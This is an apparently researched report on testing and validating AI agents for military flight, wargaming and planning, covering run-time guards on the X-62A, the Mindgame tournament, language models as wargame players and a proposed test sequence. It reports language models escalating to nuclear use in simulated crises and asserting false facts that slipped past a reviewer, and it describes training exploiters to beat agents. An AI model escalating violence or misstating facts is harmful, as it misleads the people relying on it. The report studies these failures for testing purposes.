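In the HAVE HEAT tests of April 2026, the X-62A's agents were no longer given the target's position. The aircraft carried an infrared sensor pod that tracked a real T-38 jet trainer, and the agent steered using the pod's data. Lockheed Martin (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, which reprints a text from the Test Pilot School, confirms the use of live infrared data.

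An intercept here means reaching a suitable position relative to the target, which is only the start of a fight. Lockheed Martin does not say whether the T-38 tried to escape or how many intercepts the agent attempted, so the success rate is unknown. The agent failed half the time if it needed 54 attempts to complete 27, and even if it completed all 27 it attempted, its true failure rate could still be about 10%. The result is still good evidence that the sensor, the agent and the aircraft can work together.

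The table follows the same line of work from the simulator to the latest flights.

| Test | Opponent or target | Source of the agent's data on it | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, 2020 | Pilot in a headset | Simulator, exact | 5–0 for each of two agents |
| X-62A, December 2022 | Simulated aircraft | Supplied directly | No win count |
| X-62A, September 2023 | F-16 with a pilot | Supplied directly | Officials declined to give it |
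| HAVE HEAT, April 2026 | T-38 trainer | Live infrared sensor | 27 intercepts, attempts unknown |

The most complete results come from the least realistic test. As the conditions became more like combat, the published information about performance became thinner.

### Guards that limit what an agent can do

The safety pilots in these aircraft could disengage the agent. A *run-time guard* is software that can do a similar job more smoothly. It checks commands during flight and alters any that would break a set limit, whether from a person or an agent. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues tested one on the X-62A in September 2024 (*Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026).

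Their guard uses a *control barrier function*, a measure of how far the aircraft is from danger. The developers first write each limit as a function h of the aircraft's state x, which is positive inside the limit and negative outside it. For an altitude floor, h is the height above the floor. But h alone is not enough, because an aircraft diving steeply just above the floor still has a positive h but can no longer avoid crossing the floor.

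The guard therefore also needs a backup manoeuvre, in this case a level turn through 180 degrees. It repeatedly predicts what would happen if the backup began immediately, and computes

h_I(x) = the smaller of (the lowest h along the predicted path) and (h_b at its end)

where h_b is positive if the aircraft has completed the turn. As long as h_I is positive, a safe way out remains. The guard then blends two commands:

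(1 − λ) × (pilot's command) + λ × (backup command), with λ = e^(−β·h_I)

The constant β sets how early the guard intervenes. Far from any limit, h_I is large, λ is almost 0 and the pilot has full control. As h_I falls to 0, λ rises to 1 and the backup takes over. The two commands have equal weight when β·h_I = 0.69.

The guard completed all 14 test points in five flights. A human pilot flew the aircraft and tried to break the limits. In one test, the pilot tried to climb above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend below a floor of 18,700 feet, but the aircraft stayed between them. In another, the pilot pulled back hard to demand far more than the permitted 4 g (four times the force of gravity). The guard cut the command to 4 g, but the measured load exceeded the limit by fractions of a g.

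That small excess matters because the guard's mathematical guarantee rules it out. The guarantee holds for a model that treats the aircraft as a single point, ignores wind, and assumes that the load follows the command after a simple delay and never overshoots. The guard therefore also has a gap between its model and real flight. Here the gap was small, and engineers who have measured it in flight can allow for it by setting the limit slightly lower.

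A guard like this is valuable because it limits the aircraft's height, load and position whatever the agent's neural network commands, and it works without anyone having to understand that network. But it doesn't cover tactics, so an agent that flew straight and level in front of an enemy's gun would still be within all these limits.

The guard can also change how an agent fights. If the agent trained without it, the altered commands may put the aircraft in situations that never arose in training, much as deleting actions did with Kujur's poker agents. Developers therefore need to test the agent and the guard together. This was not possible in the September 2024 flights because a person was flying. HAVE HOLIDAYS, which ran alongside HAVE HEAT in April 2026, put another company's agent on the X-62A and tested safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users.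 The Test Pilot School's text includes no measurements from HAVE HOLIDAYS.

### Drone racing, with the losses published

Unlike the fighter tests, drone racing has a published count of real-world wins and losses. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann et al., *Nature*, 2023) describes Swift, an agent that flew a small racing drone using an onboard camera and motion sensors. The developers trained Swift in simulation, then recorded real flights, measured the simulator's errors, adjusted the simulator to account for them and trained the policy further.

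Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and set the fastest time. These results show that it could compete with them outside the simulator, but 25 races are too few to establish that it was better.

Swift lost ten races. It collided with the opponent's drone in four, hit a gate in another four, and was slower in only two, so lap times alone would not explain most of its defeats. Kaufmann and colleagues also report that Swift had not been trained to recover from a crash, which human pilots can sometimes do, and that its vision could fail if a change in the light altered how the track looked.

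A race is a much easier test of tactics than a dogfight, because a pilot can win by flying a fixed course quickly, whatever the opponent does. Still, publishing the reasons for each loss did the developers little harm. An air force could keep its tactics secret and still publish the number of fights, the share won and the broad causes of defeat.

### VENOM and the move beyond visual range

There is only one X-62A, which limits the number of tests it can fly. The Air Force and DARPA have therefore modified several standard F-16s under the VENOM programme. DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026) reports that these aircraft began flying in June 2026 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, and that an agent first controlled one in the air in July. A pilot stays in the cockpit and can retake control with a switch. According to DARPA (2026), the equipment works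 without changes to the jet's core software. Neither account describes a fight, so the July flights are evidence about the equipment, not tactics.

DARPA's next programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), will use the VENOM aircraft. It focuses on combat beyond visual range between groups of aircraft, where agents must work with partial and uncertain information. Valpiani, who by then managed AIR, acknowledged that "many hard questions remain" about how such agents would perform in real warfare and whether people could trust them.

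Flight tests will resolve fewer of these questions for long-range combat than they did for dogfights. The outcome at long range depends heavily on radar, jamming and missiles. Test aircraft do not fire live missiles at each other, so software has to calculate whether a shot would have hit. If the software uses the wrong range for an enemy missile, an agent can win a test fight between real aircraft with a tactic that would get it shot down in war.

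The number of fights needed is another obstacle. Suppose an agent would win 60% of its fights against a certain kind of opponent. Testers would need about 200 fights to have an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 95% confidence, that it was better than even. They would have to keep the policy frozen throughout, which the X-62A team did not do, and the result would apply only to that kind of opponent. Training an opponent to beat the agent, as was done against KataGo, would take far more fights than aircraft can fly.

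Most tactical testing will therefore have to stay in simulation, where fights cost less to run. Test flights can make the simulation more trustworthy if testers record the same manoeuvres in the air and in simulation, then publish how far they differ. They should choose the manoeuvres that the trained agent relies on most.

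## What armed forces now do with AI in wargames and planning

Wargame staffs use AI quite differently from the flight programmes. In most of the cases armed forces have made public, the AI is a language model or an analysis tool, and people still command both sides. The system most similar to the Go and Stratego agents is an AI opponent that US Marines and others began playing in December 2026, and no results from those games are public yet.

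### WarMatrix and the Air Force's request

The US Air Force first used the WarMatrix system in GE 26, a two-week wargame in Virginia that ended on 27 March 2026 and involved more than 150 people. The Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026) describes WarMatrix as connecting existing models and data and using AI to speed up analysis, while people keep control of planning and adjudication.

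The Air Force credits WarMatrix with faster scenario development, repeatable adjudication and a better record of decisions and evidence. It gives no figure for the time saved and no comparison with a game run without the system. The better record is probably the most useful benefit, because analysts can trace a surprising result to the model that produced it. Repeatable adjudication means only that the same orders lead to the same losses, not that those losses are accurate.

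Players in GE 26 completed a little over six moves, each covering 24 hours of the war. The Air Force wants some simulations to run far faster than that. Stassis (2026) reports in Military Times that at the end of 2025 the Air Force was looking for technology that could simulate a conflict 10,000 times faster than real time. A simulated day would then take less than nine seconds, and one computer could play about 300,000 one-day battles in a month. KataGo trained on 57 million games. Playing that many battles would take 190 such computers a month, which a large defence ministry could afford. But the 10,000-fold speed is a target the Air Force has set for industry, and a simulator can also gain speed by leaving things out, as RET did with fuel and fatigue.

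In November 2025, the Air Force also asked industry for AI agents to represent "every entity" in a wargame. The agents would act on their own in real time and could play against each other, or with or against people. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) mentions this request in its report on a talk given on 30 November 2026 by Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force department's studies and analysis. Niewood said the department definitely planned to use the same AI tools for both the American side and the adversary. He also suggested that "personas" of commanders might help to represent the fog of war, which the Air Force doesn't really know how to include in its games.

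Using the same tools for both sides saves work, but as in self-play, a blind spot that both sides share won't show up in the games. Niewood himself said that adversaries "may think differently than we do". At the same event, retired general David Deptula noted that China has not recently fought a major regional war that Americans could observe. He offered this as a reason to simulate Chinese decisions in more depth, but it also means analysts have little real behaviour to check a simulated Chinese commander against.

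### The Mindgame tournament

Marine Corps University is running a tournament called Mindgame from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027. Marines, other US service members, defence civilians and contractors, and allied personnel play online against an AI opponent in *Command Professional Edition*. MeriTalk's *Marine Corps' New 'Fight Club' Pits Humans Against AI* (2026) describes two scenarios: a battle between two carrier strike groups and an engagement with a drone swarm. The university gives preference to applicants who already know *Command*.

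Players can face the AI many times, as long as software licences are available. They must complete at least five games in each scenario to enter the final standings. The university then averages each player's five best scores in each scenario and combines the two averages. No results had appeared by 4 December, three days after the start.

The tournament could become the best public test so far of how an agent in a professional wargame holds up when people play it repeatedly. Players have four months to compete, with an online scoreboard and prizes to motivate them. Only their five best scores count, so a bad game does them no harm. This gives them the freedom they need to look for weaknesses by trying tactics that would normally be foolish. They also get a language model that answers questions about data from their finished games, which may help them notice what works.

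If the agent has a weakness that people can find, scores against it should rise during the tournament, perhaps with a few players suddenly pulling ahead. But scores will also rise as people get used to *Command* and the scenarios. The organisers could separate these causes by having the same players face an ordinary scripted opponent before and after the tournament. Players who have improved generally should also do better against the scripted opponent, but a trick that exploits the agent shouldn't help them there.

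The official standings will be a poor measure of the agent's strength, because the average of a player's best five scores tends to rise with the number of games played. Suppose a player never improves and scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. That player's expected standing is 50 after five games and about 62 after 20. The scoreboard also gives anyone who discovers a trick a reason to keep it secret until April. To judge the agent, outsiders would need a record of every game in order, including those the humans lost, and of any change to the agent.

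*A Poker-Playing Robot Goes to Work for the Pentagon* (Simonite, 2019) reports that Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University founded Strategy Robot, the company that developed the agent, in 2018 to adapt his lab's methods for government use. Sandholm had already worked on games with hidden information, leading the team behind Libratus, a program that beat four top players at no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017. He also helped develop Obscuro, the Fog of War chess program.

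Little is public about the tournament agent. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*, quotes the announcement in which the Marine Corps promises an opponent that is "not a scripted computer opponent" and that uses computational game theory to generate and adapt courses of action. The announcement doesn't state whether the agent learned by self-play, how much it searches before it acts, or whether its policy stays frozen for the four months. The Marine Corps also promises that the agent adjusts its strategy during a game, but the policy could still be frozen, because a frozen policy also responds to what it observes. If the developers update the agent in February, a drop in human scores might reflect only a repaired fault.

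*Strategy Robot*, an entry in the company directory Craft, lists "opponent exploitation AI" among the firm's products. A program that exploits an opponent's habits usually has to depart from equilibrium play, and an opponent who notices can exploit that departure. Whether the Marines' AI opponent exploits players' habits is not public, but it would affect how much players could gain from studying it.

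The announcement also describes the tournament as a step towards "Super Intelligence" in wargaming. The Trump administration prefers this term for AI of any kind, so its use is not evidence of how capable the agent is.

### Language models as players

Many current wargame tools use language models, neural networks trained to predict text. The organisers describe the scenario and the role in written instructions, called a *prompt*, and the model writes its move. This requires no combat simulator or training run, and the model can negotiate or issue a press statement as well as move ships. But the model has usually not been trained on the game, so its weaknesses differ from those of a policy that learned by self-play.

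| | Self-play policy | Language-model player |
|---|---|---|
| Source of its behaviour | Results of simulated games | Mostly human text, plus the prompt |
| How users change its aim | Change the reward and retrain | Rewrite the prompt |
| Typical failure | Errors in rarely reached positions; tactics that rely on simulator flaws | Broken rules, false facts, sensitivity to wording |
| Useful first test | Train an opponent against it | Repeat the game with altered prompts and check its facts |

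Language models had trouble following the rules in the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's November 2025 experiment, *Frontlines of Rasputitsa*. When they played the whole game without people, they produced a coherent story but made "critical procedural failures". In a later phase with human players, the staff supplied the rules in a more structured format, and the models followed them significantly better. The centre gives no error counts, so the size of the improvement is unknown. A self-play agent rarely has this problem, because its simulator normally limits it to legal moves.

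A game at George Mason University in the same month tested a language model as a political adversary. ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia in a crisis over a Russian drilling platform near Svalbard, inside Norway's exclusive economic zone. Fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from 12 countries played NATO. Wolfe (2026) explains in *Playing the Adversary* that the prompt weighted Russian institutions differently and penalised escalation, based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and domestic instability. The model had to produce one national decision in each of five turns. The attachés and four outside experts on Russia then assessed how realistic the model had been.

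They found the model's play coherent and much of it recognisably Russian. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships to block the way, protested at the UN, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and staged media footage that made the inspection look like aggression. The attachés then disagreed about whether to press on or show restraint, the kind of dilemma a good human opponent creates.

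The outside experts considered this version of Russia too rational. It never made a direct nuclear threat or took a disproportionate step in anger. One expert compared Russia's real approach to a repeated game of chicken, in which each side counts on the other to back down first, and saw little of that in the model's play. Wolfe suggests this is likely because the prompt penalised escalation and because language models tend towards the reasoned consensus of the texts they learned from. One game with one prompt isn't enough to tell which mattered more.

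The model also got facts wrong. It cited a 1974 maritime convention to justify a "Scientific Safety Zone", but the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention doesn't provide for such zones. It also offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia doesn't sell to Poland. Both errors got past a gamemaster who was reviewing the model's moves for obvious errors.

The experiment's most serious limitation is that no human team played Russia in the same scenario. The experts might have criticised a human team just as much, and they knew they were judging an AI. They also judged plausibility rather than accuracy, and a real government can surprise experts. Wolfe concedes that validating such behaviour is inherently difficult. The game is good evidence that a language model can give experienced officers realistic problems to discuss, which may be enough for training. Using the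 same moves to forecast Russian policy would be risky.

### What makes a language model escalate?

The George Mason model was too cautious, but models in other experiments have been alarmingly aggressive. Kenneth Payne found that language models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of his simulated crises. League and Dawson (2026) expected similar results in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, in which models played Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute.

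League and Dawson tried three versions. In the first, the models set their own goals and avoided war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red also had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models avoided both war and demonstrations. In the third, Red had the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie attribute such escalation to the models' training text, which they believe contains far more about coercion and deterrence than about de-escalation. League and Dawson propose that the game's objectives cause it, but admit that they ran each version too few times to tell which explanation is right. If three runs of one version all end without nuclear use, the true rate of nuclear use could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Their games also differed from Payne's in letting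 the models write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu.

An experiment could separate these causes by testing all four combinations of goals (set or open) and moves (free or from a menu), with many runs of each. This should be affordable, because no people have to play. Until someone runs it, a staff should treat a language model's tendency to escalate as a property of the model, the prompt and the game together. Adding one sentence about Red's aims, even just to clarify the scenario, could turn a simulated crisis that ends peacefully into a nuclear war.

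A self-play agent's aims also matter a great deal. The agent that always stands firm does so because its developers rewarded only relative gains. But developers must write down the reward before training starts, so testers can ask to see it. With a language model, part of the aim comes from the prompt and part from training text that the wargame staff can't inspect.

### Language models as analysts

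Language models also help analyse wargames that people play. More than 700 people took part in Global 21, the largest wargame the US Naval War College has held, which ran for nine days of 20 hours each. Analysts fed game data into MAGE, an AI system from the Air Force Wargaming Institute. They sensibly kept its findings separate from their own until they compared the two, so the AI's findings could not influence theirs.

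According to Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, AI tools can struggle to recognise which player decisions mattered and to combine information from different sources. The AI and the new simulation tools also needed much more computing equipment, expert staff and space. Armed forces that adopt AI to make wargames cheaper should therefore expect higher costs at first.

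### Should agents help to make real plans?

An AI's failures matter more in planning than in training games, because a bad plan can get people killed. In May 2026, the Department of Defense's *Game-Theoretic AI for Robust Course of Action (COA) Generation and Wargaming* (2026) invited proposals for an agent that learns by self-play in detailed simulations and produces plans close to a Nash equilibrium. What appears to be the full text, on the contracting website G2Xchange, argues that planners work slowly and examine only a "vanishingly small fraction" of the possible courses of action for either side. It adds that an agent that learns both sides by self-play needs no prior assumptions about the enemy's tactics, so it might find threats and opportunities that a staff would miss.

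Staffs tend to prepare for the enemy they expect. Agents trained by self-play do not start from assumptions about tactics, which is a strong argument for using them to suggest plans. But their developers still decide which weapons and moves exist, how well they work and what counts as winning.

Some measurements support the claim that AI produces more options. In 2025, the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH, in which people and software worked on battle-management problems. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that Canada and the UK took part. In the second experiment, the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams of people alone, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*. Neither result shows whether the options were good. DefenseScoop's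 *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* says a later experiment demonstrated that AI can significantly improve command and control, but speed and the number of options alone could not support so broad a claim.

More options also mean more checking. A staff that normally compares three plans would have 90 to check if the software gave it 30 times as many. At ten minutes each, checking what the software produced in seconds would take 15 hours. The staff could let the software rank the plans and look only at the top few, but it would then be relying on that ranking to be sound.

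*Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems* (Bunch, Hou and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, examines the risks of reinforcement learning for this kind of use. It focuses on "broad" applications, which are large processes with many steps that lead to a few consequential decisions by a commander. The researchers expect the Department of Defense to have trouble hiring and keeping people with the necessary skills. Larger applications also need more training data, and may need more than the department can supply. The researchers found proposed solutions to many of the individual problems, but none that would solve all the problems a broad application is likely to have.

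Bunch and colleagues also expect people to distrust recommendations they cannot evaluate, which may limit reinforcement learning to processes that people already carry out. They therefore advise the department to begin with narrow problems and move on to broader ones.

Part of this assessment may already be too pessimistic, because Ataraxos has since shown that the computing for a narrow problem can be cheap. The worry about simulations and data holds up better, because a game of *Command* is still slow to simulate. Distrust is also reasonable, because KataGo's estimates of its own chances have been badly wrong, so a planner can't rely on an agent's confidence to decide which recommendations need checking.

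Supporters can reply that a staff needs to check only the plan, not the neural network that produced it. Checking a plan is often much easier than making one. Officers can work out whether the fuel will last, whether the bridges will carry the tanks and whether the missiles are in range.

The enemy's reactions are much harder to check. A game-theoretic agent's recommendation includes a response to whatever the enemy does. If the enemy makes five decisions with three options each, there are 243 possible sequences. A staff could examine only some of them before a deadline, and the plan's weakness might lie in any of the others. The agent may also recommend choosing between plans at random so that the enemy can't predict the choice. If a commander then asks why it picked one plan over another, part of the answer is chance.

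The text on G2Xchange tries to address this by requiring plans made of familiar doctrinal components and explanations that commanders can understand, and it rules out a "monolithic neural network". This would make plans easier to check, but like the expert-written scripts that Goodman and colleagues discussed, it could exclude the unfamiliar plans that justified using an agent. The text's most important criterion is the ability to beat experienced red teams. A good red team would catch many bad plans, but people play too slowly to try many lines of attack.

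MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, has handed a game-theory planning tool called SMACS to the Joint Staff while validation continues. MITRE reports that outside reviewers examined the tool and that it behaved stably in sensitivity analyses, which vary the inputs to see how much the results change. Stability matters because a plan should not depend on tiny differences in a missile's range, but a stable tool can still give the same wrong answer across many different inputs.

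A staff should therefore decide how to use these agents based on how much time it has. Months before a possible conflict, it can replay a surprising plan in a second simulator, ask officers to play the enemy against it, and discard it if it fails. A bad suggestion then wastes some work. In the middle of a battle, a recommendation that arrives in ten seconds is most valuable if the commander acts on it immediately, which leaves no time to check whether it is wrong.

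## How to validate an agent for a stated use

An agent may be good enough to train officers but unfit to advise on a real plan, so testers have to validate it for a particular use. They also have to test the agent itself, because evidence that a simulator is realistic does not carry over to what an agent learned in it.

### Verification, validation and accreditation

Military modellers distinguish three tasks. *Verification* means checking that software does what its designers specified. *Validation* means checking that a model is accurate enough for its intended use. *Accreditation* is an official decision to accept the model for that use.

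Suppose the designers of a naval simulator specified that a missile hits 60% of the time. The simulator passes verification if its simulated missiles hit at that rate. If the real missile hits only 40% of the time, the simulator fails validation for any use where the difference matters. An official might still accredit it for teaching staffs to pass orders, but should not accredit it for comparing plans of attack.

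DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, advises testers to tailor validation to the specific use. It also advises focusing on the full system as well as its parts, because sound components can still form a poor model of the real thing. A trained agent is a new component that usually did not exist when testers validated the simulator.

Go is the clearest case of a valid simulator producing a faulty agent. A Go simulator reproduces the game exactly, yet KataGo lost almost every game to an adversary that amateurs could beat. A combat simulator's close match with records of ordinary exercises is weak evidence that it is accurate in the unusual situations a trained agent may reach. Still, an artificial opponent used only in its simulator can give officers good practice, even if the simulator gives some of its missiles too much range.

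### What the official rules cover

The main US policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires tests that give sufficient confidence that a weapon will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Tests against a few scripted opponents could not meet that standard. But the directive covers only weapons, so it does not apply to an agent that just plays the enemy in a wargame or suggests plans.

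The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out procedures for operational tests of AI. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning until test procedures for it mature. An armed drone with a reinforcement-learned agent would therefore have to meet the directive's requirement for rigorous tests without the manual's procedures, although the department's general rules on operational tests would still apply.

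One reason for the delay may be that an agent's test data depend on the agent. Testers can use a fixed set of photographs to check a program that recognises ships, because its answer to one photograph doesn't affect which one it sees next. But an agent's actions change what it observes next, so testers can't prepare the situations in advance and have to prepare the scenarios, opponents and simulators that will produce them.

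Several of the manual's rules would still suit such an agent. Testers must keep an independent test set, hidden from the developers, that includes unfamiliar conditions. They must also test the model as part of the complete system, including the people who use it, and consider how the model's behaviour might change when engineers compress it to run on other hardware.

The Department of Defense has separate rules for simulators. Instruction 5000.61 covers the verification, validation and accreditation of simulations in general, and *DoDM 5000.102* (2024) adds procedures for simulators critical to operational and live-fire tests. A simulator used only to train an agent or run a wargame would not obviously fall into that category.

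In 2025, the Department of Defense added advice on developmental testing, which engineers do while they are still building a system. It released the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) in February and completed another guidebook, on autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025), in September. The department concedes in its overview, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, that many AI components have become difficult to test comprehensively and that the methods are still emerging. LawAI reports that the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the department uses.

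The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update to the weapons directive within 90 days and a review every year. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The deadline fell on 3 September, but no updated text appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 text is the latest version outsiders can check. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes officials as largely unforthcoming about how the department applies the directive in particular cases.

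American allies have broad principles too. The British defence ministry's 2024 policy on dependable AI, JSP 936, is not limited to weapons. NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, which its members adopted in 2021, call for well-defined uses and for testing throughout a system's life, but they do not specify how many games an agent should play or how hard testers should try to beat it. An organisation that wants to validate a wargame agent will have to design much of the test programme itself.

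### A sequence of tests

In the sequence below, most of the tests that need fewer resources come first, so that a bad agent fails before officers spend time on it. An agent can fail at each step for a reason that the earlier steps might not reveal.

| Step | Result that should reject the agent |
|---|---|
| State the intended use | Nobody can specify what decision will depend on the agent |
| Hold out scenarios and opponents | It performs well only in conditions it trained on |
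| Train opponents against it | An affordable exploiter beats it too often for its role |
| Perturb the simulator | Its advantage disappears within the known uncertainty |
| Use an independently built simulator | Its tactics work in only one simulator |
| Let skilled people play it repeatedly | They find a trick that keeps working |
| Move to hardware or a live exercise, if the role allows | Real delays, sensors or crews make it fail |
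| Monitor it in use | It meets situations outside the tested range |
| Retest after every update | The new version fails where the old one passed |

A useful statement of intended use names the agent's role, the simulator version, the range of forces and objectives, who will play, and how often. It should also state what anyone may conclude from the games. If an analyst later searches a training agent's records for new tactics, that is a new use and needs its own validation. AcqNotes, a reference site on US defence procurement, lists standard templates for accreditation and validation plans in which an organisation could record all this.

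### Held-out scenarios and opponents

Testers should hold out whole kinds of scenario, not just random draws from the generator that produced the training scenarios. In CoinRun, thousands of new levels from the original generator would all have had the coin at the right-hand end. For a naval agent, testers might hold out every scenario with islands, or every one in which the agent's side is outnumbered. They should also hold out opponents built by people outside the development team.

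Held-out tests become less informative each time developers see the results and submit another version. Suppose they submit 20 versions, each of which would lose 1% of its games. Any one version has only a 5% chance of getting through 300 games without a loss, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 63%. The test organisation should therefore limit the number of attempts or use new scenarios and opponents for the final test.

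### A search with a declared budget

Testers next train opponents to beat the frozen agent. If none of them succeeds, that result means little unless others know how hard the testers tried. Testers should therefore publish in advance the number of training games, the amount of computing as a share of that used to train the agent, the number of separate runs, and how much access the opponents will have to the agent.

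The successful attacks on KataGo's original networks used between 0.13% and 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, which is a rough guide to how much compute a serious test needs. A single run is not enough, because one of those adversaries made little progress for hundreds of GPU-days before it suddenly learned to win. Testers should start some runs from random parameters and others from tactics that experienced officers suggest.

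Searching for an exploiter is feasible even in a slow simulator. One computer can play 20,000 games of *Command* a month, so a search of a million games would take 50 computers one month. The search needs far fewer games than the 57 million KataGo needed to learn Go, because an exploiter has to beat only one opponent.

After choosing the most successful exploiter, testers should measure its win rate in fresh games. The games they used to choose it will overstate its strength, because picking the highest win rate also favors exploiters that were lucky. They should also watch the games it wins. An exploiter may win because the agent plays badly or because the simulator lets it do something impossible, and these faults need different repairs.

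### Changes to the simulator

Testers should change the simulator's assumptions one at a time and then together. They might shorten radar range, lower missile hit rates or delay orders. For each assumption, they should find how large an error would remove the agent's advantage and compare that with the uncertainty in the real value. If a plan stops working when a missile's hit rate falls from 60% to 55%, and the real rate could be between 50% and 70%, the staff should not rely on the plan.

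Testers cannot try every combination of settings, but many faults need only one or two unusual settings to appear. The Department of Defense lists *combinatorial testing*, which systematically covers interactions between settings, among the methods for testing AI. If ten assumptions have five settings each, fewer than 100 well-chosen combinations can include every possible pair of settings from different assumptions. Testers would need to play several games with each combination, and could still miss a fault that requires three particular settings at once.

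Perturbation changes the simulator's numbers but not its structure. If the program has no model of fuel, no setting will make the ships run out of it. The next step is therefore to test the frozen agent in a simulator that another team built. This is a form of *differential testing*, in which testers compare similar programs and treat any disagreement as a sign of a fault. Engineers can use the disagreement to narrow their search for the fault, though it doesn't show which simulator is wrong.

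Agreement between the simulators is useful only if they are independent. If two teams copied their missile data from the same table, both simulators will reproduce any error in it. Testers also have to check the connection between the agent and the new simulator before they blame the policy for a failure. In *BVR Sim*, the wrong flight-controller settings alone cut one policy's win rate in the F-22 from 80% to zero.

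### People, hardware and updates

Skilled players can find faults that an exploiter would miss if its search stopped too early or went in an unhelpful direction. Testers should tell the players that the policy is frozen, let them study replays and pay them for finding a repeatable way to win. Whether the players win more often as they go matters more than their total wins. If ten officers play 20 games each, testers can compare the officers' first five games with their last five, which gives 50 games in each group and about a 70% chance of detecting a rise in win rate from 10% to 30%. Having the officers play a scripted opponent before and after these games would show how much of the rise came from general practice.

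An agent that flies an aircraft should be tested on hardware, together with any run-time guard that can change its commands, but an agent that plays only in a simulator doesn't need hardware tests. An agent that advises on plans can be only partly tested this way, because a live exercise can test parts of a plan, such as how long a convoy takes to refuel, but not whether the plan would win a war.

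After release, testers need to know if the agent meets new conditions. The manual requires timely detection of changes in the data a system receives, and support for returning to an earlier version if a problem appears. Win rates alone may reveal problems too slowly. If an agent plays 20 games a year and its true loss rate rises from 1% to 10%, there is a 12% chance it will lose none of them. Organisers should therefore record how often it meets forces, positions or enemy actions outside its tested range.

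Projects don't always plan for monitoring, even when officials encourage it. In October 2026, the US Government Accountability Office reported on a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials from three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten are too few to represent them all, but a project that plans monitoring late may have no way to record the data.

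Any update produces an untested agent, even if it repairs only one fault. KataGo's ban on early passing stopped one attack but made another possible. Testers should keep every old exploiter and run it against each new version, but they also need to train new ones, since developers will usually have trained the agent against the old ones. A change to the simulator, the units' data or the hardware should also trigger a retest. For weapons, Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review if the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those that officials approved. Users of other agents could adopt the same list.

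### An opposing force for a naval wargame

A hypothetical naval college wants an agent to command Red, the opposing force, in a course for officers. Red must stop a Blue convoy from passing through a strait. Each team of students will play a few games, always in the same simulator, and the instructors will draw no conclusions about real tactics.

The testers prepare 60 new scenarios and five new opponents, and have the agent play each opponent once in each scenario. It wins all 300 games. If its true loss rate were p, and the games were independent, the chance of this result would be

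(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If an agent loses none of 300 independent test games, the testers can be 95% confident that its loss rate is below about 1%, because an agent with a 1% loss rate would have only about a 5% chance of getting through all 300 without a loss. With one loss the upper bound would be 1.6%, and with five losses it would be 3.5%.

The 1% applies only to those five opponents and to scenarios like the 60 in the test. Although the test had 300 games, five opponents is a small sample. Even if the testers had drawn them at random from everyone the agent might face, up to 45% of that population might be able to beat it, at 95% confidence (0.55⁵ is about 0.05). Repeating the same games would add no information if neither the players nor the simulator use randomness, because a second game from the same start would be identical to the first.

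Next, the testers train exploiters with 10% of the computing that the agent's training used. The best one wins 240 of 300 fresh games, or 80%. It sends a few cheap drone boats ahead of the convoy, and the agent fires most of its missiles at them. The earlier result is still correct, since the agent does beat the first five opponents. But its loss rate in use now depends on how many opponents know the trick. If a share q of them use it, the agent can expect to lose about

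q × 80% + (1 − q) × 1%

of its games, taking the upper bound of 1% for everyone else.

| Share of opponents who use the trick | Agent's loss rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| 5% | 5% |
| 25% | 21% |
| All | 80% |

The college could still use this agent with students who are new to it, as long as the instructors know to watch for the drone boats. The college should replace or retrain the agent once the trick spreads from one course to the next. A navy that wanted advice on defending a real strait should reject the agent, because an enemy who learned of the trick would use it every time.

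If the best exploiter had won only three of its 300 games, the upper bound on its win rate would be 2.6%. The college could then use the agent with much less supervision. The navy would have some reason to keep testing the agent but not yet to trust it, because a larger search or a different simulator might still expose a serious flaw.

### Different pass marks for different roles

The agent's perfect record against programs could even be a reason to reject it as a training opponent, because students who lose every game may learn little. Gorton and colleagues cite four requirements for realistic behaviour in simulated forces, which include the ability to support instruction but not winning. The college could make the games closer by giving Red fewer ships, but it would then have to test the agent again with the smaller force, because Palma and colleagues' agents played badly from weaker positions.

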